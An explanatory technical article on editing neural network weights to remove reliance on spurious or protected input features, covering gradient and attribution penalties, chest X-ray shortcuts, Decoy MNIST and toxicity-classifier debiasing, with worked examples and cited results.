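# Editing neural network weights to remove unwanted input features with losses derived from interpretability

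## What it means for a network to rely on an unwanted feature

A neural network relies on an unwanted feature when its prediction depends on an input, or on some property of the input, that should not affect it. Some unwanted features are spurious, meaning they correlate with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Others are protected attributes, traits of a person such as sex or race that should not affect a decision under law or policy. One way to correct the network uses interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. If an interpretability method can express the reliance as a number, further training can reduce that number.

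Hospital markings on chest X-rays are a well-documented example of an unwanted feature. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on images from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, often in a way specific to the hospital. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from each. Heatmaps of its evidence highlighted the token, among other things. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly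 chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The pneumonia network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Testing on images from the same two hospitals could not have revealed the problem, because they had the same link between hospital and pneumonia as the training images, so exploiting the link raised the score. Within a single hospital, where the hospital's identity doesn't help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the link. With pneumonia in 5% of the training patients at both sites, the AUC was 0.739 on the joint test set and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the joint test set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

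Testing on data from an outside hospital helps detect reliance on a shortcut, but it can miss one that holds there too. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that their COVID-19 networks lost half their predictive performance on outside data, and that swapping the side-markers of a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches did. Differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so some of the remaining performance was probably spurious too. Chest drains can also be a shortcut that holds across hospitals, because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network, studied by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and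 0.770 on images without. Part of this gap may be because untreated cases are harder to see, but those are the cases where a diagnosis is still useful.

Researchers call a model that is right for the wrong reason a "Clever Hans", after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was found in 1907 to be responding to the examiner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that deciding which reasons are wrong often takes domain expertise. The methods in the following sections assume that decision has already been made.

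### Terms and notation

A network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x), which here is usually a score for one class. It computes the output in layers, and the values that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, a(x). The weights θ are the adjustable numbers that determine these computations, and they stay the same from one input to the next. The pneumonia network had about seven million weights. In a typical classifier, the last layer multiplies each activation of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results.

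The loss is a number that is large when the outputs disagree with the labels. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. The input gradient is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to a very small change in, say, one pixel. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. For example, Zech and colleagues took a network trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on X-rays.

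Many features don't correspond to any single input. For example, "taken at Mount Sinai" is a property of the whole image. Researchers represent such a feature with a concept direction h, a vector in the space of activations. A simple choice is the average activation over images with the feature minus the average over images without it. Another, called a concept activation vector (CAV), is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates the two sets.

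Ordinary fine-tuning can't be expected to reduce the reliance. If the marking also predicts the label in the new data, the loss doesn't penalize using it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied one attention head, a component that weights parts of the image, and found that it concentrated on the corner text in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After all layers were fine-tuned, it still did so in 121 of the 123. This is weaker evidence of continued reliance than it seems, because disabling the head affected predictions on these images no more than on the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other components carry the same information, but the result would be the same if the head's output hardly mattered to the diagnosis.

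### The general objective

The remedy is to put the missing pressure into the loss:

total loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · R(θ)

The task loss is the ordinary training error on the labels. R measures how much the model relies on the unwanted feature, averaged over examples, and λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes that reliance. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state the objective in this general form in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They justify it on the grounds that many weight settings fit the training data equally well while relying on different features, so the labels alone are not enough to select one.

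Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ be a model with a legitimate feature x₁ and an unwanted feature x₂, and suppose that both equal the label y throughout the training data. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then has zero task loss, including the pair that uses x₂ alone. The input gradient with respect to x₂ is w₂, so R = w₂² is a natural penalty. Minimizing the task loss plus λR, for any λ above zero, gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the task loss stays at zero. Now let x₁ be a noisy copy of the label, where the label and the noise each have variance 1, and let the task loss be squared error. The best weight on the unwanted feature becomes w₂ = 1/(1 + 2λ), which is 1/3 at λ = 1 and about 0.05 at λ = 10. It never reaches zero, because x₂ helps predict the label on the training data, and accuracy on that data falls as λ grows.

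Training can use R only if it is differentiable in θ and computable for each example, since training processes the data in small batches. The number of diagnoses that flip when someone swaps the side-markers is a good measure of reliance, but a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The size of the change in the score after the swap would work, as would the input gradient at the marked pixels or the derivative of the output along h, which is the inner product of h with the gradient of f with respect to a(x).

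R should also be zero exactly when the output does not depend on the feature. Fel and colleagues prove this for a family of common measures when the output is a linear function of the activations plus a constant. Each measure is then zero if and only if the weight vector is perpendicular to h. The proof does not extend to nonlinear functions. If the output jumps steeply at some value of the feature and is flat on either side, the derivative is zero at nearly every example even though the feature decides the answer. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a low penalty does not prove that the reliance has gone, because earlier work showed that a model can be manipulated to produce almost any explanation while its predictions stay the same.

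### Three aims that are easy to confuse

"Removing" a feature can mean that the prediction does not change when the feature changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this invariance as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with the feature set to z and all else left fixed. Removal can also mean that nobody can read the feature from the activations, or that outcomes are equal across groups, for example that the network approves the same share of men and women (demographic parity). The penalty R is meant to produce invariance. Achieving one of these aims does not generally achieve the others.

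Suppose a hiring network has a single activation, which is 1 for men with a degree and women without one, and the network invites everyone whose activation is 1. Half of the men and half of the women have degrees, so half of each group is invited and outcomes are equal. The activation also contains no information about an applicant's sex, because a 1 is equally common among men and women. Yet changing an applicant's sex while keeping the degree the same always reverses the decision.

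Conversely, a network can encode a feature without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with coloured shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The same activations can serve to classify colour or shape, with different weights in the last layer, so shape can be easy to read from a colour classifier that does not use it. If the colours are evenly spread over the shapes, the classifier's outcomes are also equal across shapes. Glocker and colleagues were responding to an earlier study of chest X-rays, in which researchers froze a disease network, trained a new last layer on its activations to predict race, and took the success as a sign that the network was likely to use race in its diagnoses. They reply that a feature must be readable for the last layer to use it, but that being readable does not show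 use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested use more directly by removing a property from the activations and measuring the effect on the main task.

An invariant network can also produce unequal outcomes. A pneumonia network that used only the lungs would give the same output whatever the side-marker, but it would still flag far more images from Mount Sinai, where far more of them show pneumonia. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance implies certain fairness criteria under assumptions about how the data arose, although meeting those criteria does not imply invariance. When the label causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, an invariant predictor satisfies equalized odds, meaning that its predictions are independent of the feature among cases with the same true label. When the input causes the label and the sample is free of selection effects, an invariant predictor satisfies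 demographic parity, meaning that its predictions are independent of the feature across all cases.

If no classifier can predict group membership from the activations, then outputs computed from them have the same distribution in every group, which gives demographic parity. In practice, the claim usually covers only a limited class of classifiers, such as linear ones, and this weaker claim doesn't guarantee parity. Suppose an activation follows a bell curve around zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. A linear probe (a small classifier trained to read a feature from activations) can do no better than a constant guess, but a rule that selects everyone with an activation above 3 picks about 0.1% of the first group and 16% of the second.

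### Direct influence and influence through proxies

Deleting the unwanted input fails when other inputs carry the same information. A permitted input from which one can partly infer the unwanted feature is called a proxy. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) give a loan example in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. Past clerks set the interest rate at y = β₀ − x₁ − z, where β₀ is a base rate, x₁ the applicant's relative salary and z a code for race. The zip code, x₂, had no effect on their decisions but has correlation r with race. A model trained on all the variables reproduces the clerks' rule. If the modeller drops race before training, the best fit becomes β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂, so the zip code now affects the rate in proportion to its correlation with race.

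Penalizing only the influence of race has the same result. As λ grows, the coefficient of z shrinks to zero and the coefficient of x₂ moves to −r, so the measured reliance disappears but much of the discrimination remains. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore require both that the protected attribute have no influence and that the influence of the other features stay unchanged. The same problem arises with the X-rays. Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence, so covering the metal token would leave many other clues to the hospital.

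Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes a proxy's capacity, how accurately it can recreate the hidden attribute, from its use, whether it helps determine the prediction. Capacity is so common that an auditor could find it in almost any variable. Evidence of use is harder to get, as an experiment in Mervič's (2023) *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* illustrates. Hiding sex from a model trained on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, barely changed its predictions, and the other variables predicted sex well. The model may have used those variables as proxies, but Mervič also found that sex was among the least important inputs to begin with, so hiding it would have changed little even without proxies.

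Causal definitions make the distinction exact. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) defines direct and indirect discrimination as effects of the protected attribute on the prediction along different sets of causal paths. A model is free of either kind if changing the attribute has no effect along the corresponding paths. Somebody has to decide which paths are objectionable. For example, women applying to graduate school at Berkeley had lower admission rates than men because they chose more selective departments, and Grabowicz and colleagues note that the process was judged legal. Withholding a proxy is not always best either, because a predictor needs access to the proxy to cancel its influence on other inputs, as *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) explains.

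### Where each correction acts

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, distinguish corrections that modify the weights from those that intervene on activations while the model runs. Training with the penalty R and editing selected weights directly both change the weights θ, so the corrected network needs no extra step when it runs. However, its activations may shift during training, and a direction h that represented the feature at the start may no longer do so at the end.

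Concept erasure transforms the representation a(x) so that a stated class of predictors can no longer recover the feature from it, and some versions guarantee this mathematically. Activation steering changes the activations along a concept direction h at run time and leaves the weights as they are. Its simplest form replaces a(x) with a(x) + αh, where the number α sets the direction and size of the change. Subtracting the whole component of a(x) along h counts as erasure if the purpose is to make the feature unrecoverable, and as steering if the purpose is to alter the output.

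Anders and colleagues built two methods to correct a network's reliance on an artefact. The first adds the artefact to training images of every class, so that it no longer distinguishes between classes, and fine-tunes the network on those images. The second inserts a step that suppresses the artefact's direction in the activations and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This second method needs almost no training, and removing the step restores the original model.

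## Penalising sensitivity to marked parts of the input

When an unwanted feature has a known location, such as the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a person can mark that location and training can make the output less sensitive to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a loss on this idea. Each training example n comes with a mask A, which has a 1 for every input that the network should ignore and a 0 for every other input. The loss is

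L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here pₙₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the task loss, the second is the penalty R, which is the squared input gradient at the marked inputs, and the third is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. An example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators don't have to mark every example.

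Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, making the gradient large at the relevant inputs. They rejected it because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. The gradient should also often be small for examples far from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

They used log probabilities because these worked best in their tests. This choice influences which examples the penalty affects most. With two classes, let s be the score that determines the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p)·∂s/∂x, which is zero at p = 0.5 and close to ∂s/∂x in size when the network is confident. The gradient of p itself is p(1 − p)·∂s/∂x, which is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero for confident predictions. Trained networks tend to be confident about most of their training examples, so a penalty on the gradient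 of p would have little effect on those examples.

### One training step

A training step begins with a forward pass, which computes the network's prediction and the task loss. A first backward pass then computes the input gradient. The training program multiplies this gradient by the mask and sums the squared entries to get R. It then differentiates the total loss with respect to the weights and updates them. Because the input gradient depends on the weights, this differentiation requires the second derivative ∂²f/∂x∂θ.

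In a network with two weights, f = v · max(0, u·x₂), the input gradient is uv when u·x₂ is positive, so R = u²v². The derivative of R is 2uv² with respect to u and 2u²v with respect to v. Gradient descent on R shrinks both weights by amounts proportional to these derivatives.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced this procedure, double backpropagation, in 1992 to make networks generalize better. It takes more time and memory than ordinary training because the final backward pass has to go back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, and the computer must store the intermediate results of both. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, shows that penalizing the gradients of C outputs separately multiplies the time for double backpropagation by C, and derives a calculation that saves up to a third of that time for some common networks. Ross and colleagues avoid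 the factor of C by adding up the log probabilities first, which leaves only one gradient to compute.

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which makes the output piecewise linear in the input. The slope, and therefore R, jumps from one piece to the next. Etmann argues that averaging over batches of examples makes these jumps mostly harmless in practice.

### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts a target y, with variance 1, as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The legitimate input x₁ is y plus noise of variance 1. The spurious input x₂ is y plus independent noise of variance only 0.25, so in the training data it is the better guide. The expected squared error is

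(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + 0.25·w₂²

As in the earlier two-input example, the penalty is λ·w₂². Minimizing the error plus this penalty gives w₁ = (0.25 + λ)/(1.5 + 2λ) and w₂ = 1/(1.5 + 2λ). If x₂ later becomes independent of y but keeps its variance of 1.25, the error becomes (1 − w₁)² + w₁² + 1.25·w₂².

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Training error | Error once x₂ is independent of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 |
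| 1 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 0.276 | 0.643 |
| limit of large λ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the model gives x₂ four times the weight of x₁. Once the link breaks, its error is 1.278, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. At λ = 1, the error after the break is about half as large, and the weight on x₁ has more than doubled because the model now has to get its information from x₁.

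The training error rises at every step, so choosing λ by accuracy on similar data would give a value of zero. Ross and colleagues therefore advise against choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy when the validation data share the spurious feature. They recommend raising λ₁ until the task loss and the penalty are roughly equal. In their tests, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the network to random guessing.

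The right value also depends on the units of the input. If someone records x₂ in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger. The same predictions then need a w₂ ten times smaller, which makes the penalty a hundred times smaller.

### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers, mostly with λ₁ = 1000. Their simplest dataset contained 5 × 5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify the images. The network learned the corner rule from every random start. When the researchers masked the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, although over a wide range of settings it used a mixture of both. The switch needed masks on about 1,000 examples,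 or 5% of the dataset, but 50 masked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

For Decoy MNIST, the researchers added a grey square to a random corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The digit determined the square's shade in the training images, but the shade was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network trained and tested without squares. Masking the squares during training brought test accuracy back to 96%.

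Another dataset combined 30 measurements of breast tumours with four measurements of iris flowers that also separated the two classes. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. When they masked those measurements in training, the network was almost equally accurate whether or not the test set included them.

These results show that the penalty can change which of two available rules a network learns. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted the spurious features and could mask them perfectly.

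Ross and colleagues also tried training without human masks. They trained a network, masked the inputs where its gradients were largest, trained another network with that mask, and repeated this. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the accuracy of the network trained without squares, but by the last round the network had started to use the squares again in some cases. An expert still has to judge which of the resulting networks makes its predictions for acceptable reasons.

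### Penalizing the gradient in a region

The input gradient describes a network at one point, and in a deep network it can be very different at a point close by. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalize the largest gradient in a region around each training example. Their method, R4, replaces the penalty with

max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

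where m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ξ is a change to the input that the mask confines to the marked part. If this maximum is δ, then changing the marked inputs by less than ε can move the output by at most δ·ε. The gradient at a single point gives no such bound.

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for realistic networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. The first samples random changes and keeps the worst, and the second follows gradients to search for a bad change. Both can miss the true maximum. The third uses interval arithmetic to calculate an upper bound for the whole region. The printed formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes within the region rather than how large it is. Taken literally, they would not penalise a constant slope such as w₂ in the worked example.

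The experiments used Decoy MNIST and two similar constructed datasets. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to skin images, and Decoy IMDB adds the word "spielberg" to positive film reviews and "jonah" to negative ones. The real datasets included ISIC, where about half of the images of benign skin lesions contain colourful patches, and a set of plant images in which networks tend to use the background. The table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, on the group of test examples where it did worst.

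| Dataset | Ordinary training | 2017 penalty | R4, sampling | R4, search | R4, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1 | 64.7 | 74.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plants | 52.5 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The 2017 penalty improved on ordinary training in every row, and R4 improved on the 2017 penalty. Some of the differences are uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. On the plant images, the standard deviation was about 21 points for the 2017 penalty and 29 for the sampling version of R4. On ISIC, the 2017 penalty lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty had made the network insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

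A further test casts doubt on how much the masks contributed to the older penalty's success. Ghitu and colleagues varied the fraction of Decoy MNIST examples that had masks while keeping weight decay fixed. For every method that used weight decay, accuracy hardly changed with the number of masks, but it fell quickly when they changed the amount of weight decay. They suggest that weight decay may have been the main cause of robustness in many earlier results, or at least necessary for it. The upper-bound version of R4 worked on this dataset without weight decay and lost its advantage only when there were no masks. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the number of layers, and the bounds become too loose to be useful in large networks.

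The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage because they also suppressed inputs that the network needed, while masks that were too small had little effect on R4.

### Marking the relevant part instead

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) object that penalizing a wrong reason does not teach the network the right one. They also argue that the gradients of the task loss and the penalty can point in opposite directions and partly cancel. In their method, annotators mark a region sufficient to determine the label, such as a bird's beak.

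Training alternates between two stages. The first is ordinary training on the labels. In the second, the network processes both the original image x and a copy x′ in which everything outside the marked region is blank. An extra linear layer m then learns to make the activations for x resemble those for x′, by minimizing

KL(softmax a(x′) ‖ softmax m(a(x)))

Softmax turns the activations into probability distributions, and KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Only the extra layer changes in this stage, so no single update applies both losses to the same weights. The loss contains no input gradient, so it doesn't require double backpropagation.

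Tao and Shokri trained on at most 1,500 images at a time. The tasks were to tell whether a triangle points up or down, to distinguish schematic foxes from cats by head shape, and to distinguish photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. In one test, they added squares to the training images, with the position or colour of the squares correlated with the class, and measured accuracy on images without squares. With 60 bird photographs, accuracy was 69.8% after training on labels alone, 73.3% with the 2017 penalty and 87.8% with their method. With 100 triangles, the figures were 60.6%, 57.5% and 78.4%.

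In most of their experiments, the 2017 penalty did no better than training on labels alone, which conflicts with the large gains that Ghitu and colleagues measured. The very small training sets may explain part of the difference. The penalty strengths are also hard to compare. Tao and Shokri set theirs to 0.001 on the two synthetic tasks, a millionth of the usual value in the 2017 experiments, although they too aimed to make the two terms similar in size.

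They also raise the more basic objection that if someone already knows the spurious feature, it is simpler to remove it from the data and train on what is left. In the worked example, a very large λ gives the same model as leaving out x₂. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because even human masks can be imprecise, and deleting a region destroys any useful information it contains.

### Concept-guided fine-tuning

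A method can combine both kinds of marking and use software to draw the masks. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) does this for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and combine them through attention. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes visible parts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation program finds them in the images. The mask S covers every part the program finds.

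In place of the input gradient, Elisha and colleagues use AttnLRP, a method that passes the output score back through the layers and divides it among the patches. This gives each patch a relevance Φ between 0 and 1. The alignment loss is

0.5 · (average of −log Φ inside S) + 1.2 · (average of −log(1 − Φ) outside S)

The first term of the alignment loss rewards relevance on the object's parts, and the second penalizes relevance everywhere else. A separate consistency loss trains the network to stay confident in the class it already predicts. Without it, the relevance maps matched the masks closely, but accuracy fell severely. The total loss weights alignment at 0.8 and consistency at 0.2.

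Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned three transformers and, with an adapted relevance calculation, one convolutional network. They used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Average accuracy across the four networks rose by 7.3 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard models misclassify, and by 6.1 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs vary in background and viewpoint. On classes absent from the fine-tuning images, the gains were 8.0 and 6.5 points, so the networks had not just memorised cues for particular classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs changed by less than half a point.

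The 2017 penalty did less well in the same setting. It raised the accuracy of one transformer, ViT-B, on images with rotated objects from 40.3% to 44.8%, while concept-guided fine-tuning raised it to 52.2%. An earlier method that aligns relevance maps with a mask of the whole object reached 51.7%, so most of the gain on this test did not depend on naming the object's parts.

On ImageNet-A, the original ViT-B scored 16.1% and the fine-tuned version scored 24.1%. Removing the loss term that penalizes relevance outside the mask lowered the fine-tuned score to 19.1%, while removing the term that rewards relevance inside the mask left it at 24.1%. This supports the 2017 decision to suppress irrelevant inputs, at least on this dataset. On a set of artistic images, rewarding relevance inside the mask improved the score by about two points.

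The paper's scores for fine-tuned ViT-B on ImageNet-A range from 24.1% to 27.9% across comparisons, so smaller differences deserve little weight, including the 1.9-point advantage that Elisha and colleagues report for masks of parts over masks of whole objects. They also found that the relevance maps matched human outlines of the objects better after fine-tuning, but the loss trains the maps to do roughly that. The accuracy gains are better evidence, although they measure general robustness, not the removal of one specified feature.

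### Where marking the input fails

Masks are expensive to make by hand, with Tao and Shokri citing prices of 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box on it. They can still be worth the money. On the fox and cat images, 100 examples with labels and boxes would cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy with their method, while 500 examples with labels alone would cost $6.00 and gave 75.4%. Automatic masks avoid the manual work, but Elisha and colleagues warn that the proposed concepts may be imprecise or incomplete in specialized fields such as medical imaging. Their segmentation program also finds fewer parts when these occupy less than 2% of the image, so it could miss features as small as a side-marker.

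A mask selects regions of an image, so it cannot isolate a property of the whole image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a mask that covered all the evidence would also cover the lungs. Masks have the same problem with a patient's sex or a scanner's overall contrast. A penalty along a concept direction can address such features because it does not need a location.

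Masking one shortcut can increase reliance on another, as Li and colleagues showed in 2023. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and respond that annotators need to find all the shortcuts first. That is difficult when there are many, as with the hospital cues in an X-ray.

Even with a perfect mask, the penalty fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is min(1, 4·x₂), where x₂ is the visibility of a marking, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The output rises with a slope of 4 until x₂ = 0.25 and then stays at 1. At x₂ = 1 the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet removing the marking would change the output from 1 to 0. A small change in the weights leaves the slope at zero, so the penalty has no gradient with which to update them.

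The problem would be detectable in images without the marking, where x₂ = 0 and the slope is 4, but only if annotators had masked the place where the marking would have been. In the ISIC data, only images that contain a patch have masks. A network whose response to the patches had saturated in this way would therefore incur no penalty on any masked image. R4 would detect the slope from x₂ = 1 only if its region extended more than 0.75 from that point. Integrated gradients, which average the slope along a path from a baseline input to the actual input, would register the full change of 1 if the baseline were an image without the marking.

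## Penalising the contribution of named words and protected attributes

A penalty on the input gradient misses an input whose influence has levelled off. An attribution instead measures how much an input contributed to a particular prediction. It suits unwanted features that are separate, named inputs, such as a word in a comment or a column in a table.

### Integrated gradients

Several of the losses in this section use integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The attribution of input i is

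IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the formula takes the gradient moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and multiplying it by the change in xᵢ gives the contribution. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line.

The attributions of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. So if only one input differs from the baseline, its attribution is the whole change in the output. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, but on the path from a baseline of 0 the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

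A penalty on the attribution can correct a saturated response. Let f(x) = 1 − c·max(0, 1 − x), where the weight c starts at 1. At x = 2, the integrated gradient from a baseline of 0 is f(2) − f(0) = c. Penalising its square shrinks c towards zero, where the output no longer depends on x.

An input can have an attribution of zero and still matter. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path from the baseline to the input, so it gets an attribution of 1 and x₂ gets zero. A penalty on the attribution of x₂ would therefore be zero, even though setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

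Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only integrated gradients satisfies their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The straight-line path therefore remains an assumption.

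### Identity words in a toxicity classifier

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used integrated gradients to correct a toxic-comment classifier they had trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before the correction, the classifier gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

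Their loss is

total loss = task loss + λ · Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the attribution of word i to the toxic class and tᵢ is a target. The target is zero for every word on a list of identity terms, and the penalty ignores all other words. The network represents each word as an embedding, a list of 128 numbers, and aᵢ is the sum of the attributions of those numbers. After training with this loss, the classifier gave "I am gay" a score of 0.141 and "I am straight" a score of 0.144. The average attribution of "gay" in the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

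The Wikipedia test comments have the same bias as the training comments, so Liu and Avci also tested the classifier on templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "You are a moronic ___", filled with different identity words. The choice of identity word should not affect the classification. The false-positive gap is the sum, over all identity words, of the absolute difference between the word's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so it can exceed 1. The false-negative gap is defined in the same way. The table also gives the F1 score on the Wikipedia comments, which is high only if the classifier finds most toxic comments and flags few others.

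| Training method | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | F1, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.728 |
| More weight on comments with identity words | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.739 |
| One token in place of all identity words | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.607 |
| Attribution penalty from the start | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.752 |
| Attribution penalty in fine-tuning only | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.720 |

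Replacing every identity word with the same token necessarily closes the gaps, because sentences that differ only in the identity word become identical. It also lowered F1 on the real comments from 0.728 to 0.607. Liu and Avci suggest that the replacement discards useful information along with the bias, whereas the penalty discourages the network from using that information but lets it keep some.

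The fine-tuned version is the ordinary classifier trained with the penalty for two more passes through the data. Fine-tuning removed the false-positive gap, although AUC on the templates was slightly lower than with token replacement. The classifier also missed more abuse. Toxic comments that it failed to flag made up 6.4% of the Wikipedia comments that mention an identity word, compared with 5.7% before fine-tuning.

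The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, because the program computed the gradient at 50 points along each path and then differentiated the result. With ten points, training took six minutes. To save time, Liu and Avci did not let the penalty update the embeddings directly, but the embeddings still adapted through the task loss as the other weights changed. In the ordinary classifier, the words with embeddings closest to that of "gay" were insults. After training with the penalty, the closest was the blank token used to pad short comments.

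Liu and Avci chose the penalty strength λ by F1 on held-out comments, which share the bias of the training data. Ross and colleagues had advised against this method because it can favour no penalty at all. Here it led to a λ of one million, because the penalty improved F1 even on the biased data. This may be partly because the identity words predicted toxicity poorly there too.

The corrected classifier ignores an identity word even when someone uses it as an insult. People also have to write the list of words, and the template test doesn't show how the classifier treats words missing from the list.

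This early evidence comes from a small convolutional network that processes phrases of two to four words. Du, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence*, later tried the same penalty on another small convolutional network, which classified template sentences as angry or joyful. The penalty did about as well as their own method. These results don't show how the penalty would work in a transformer, where attention can carry information about an identity word into the activations at other positions.

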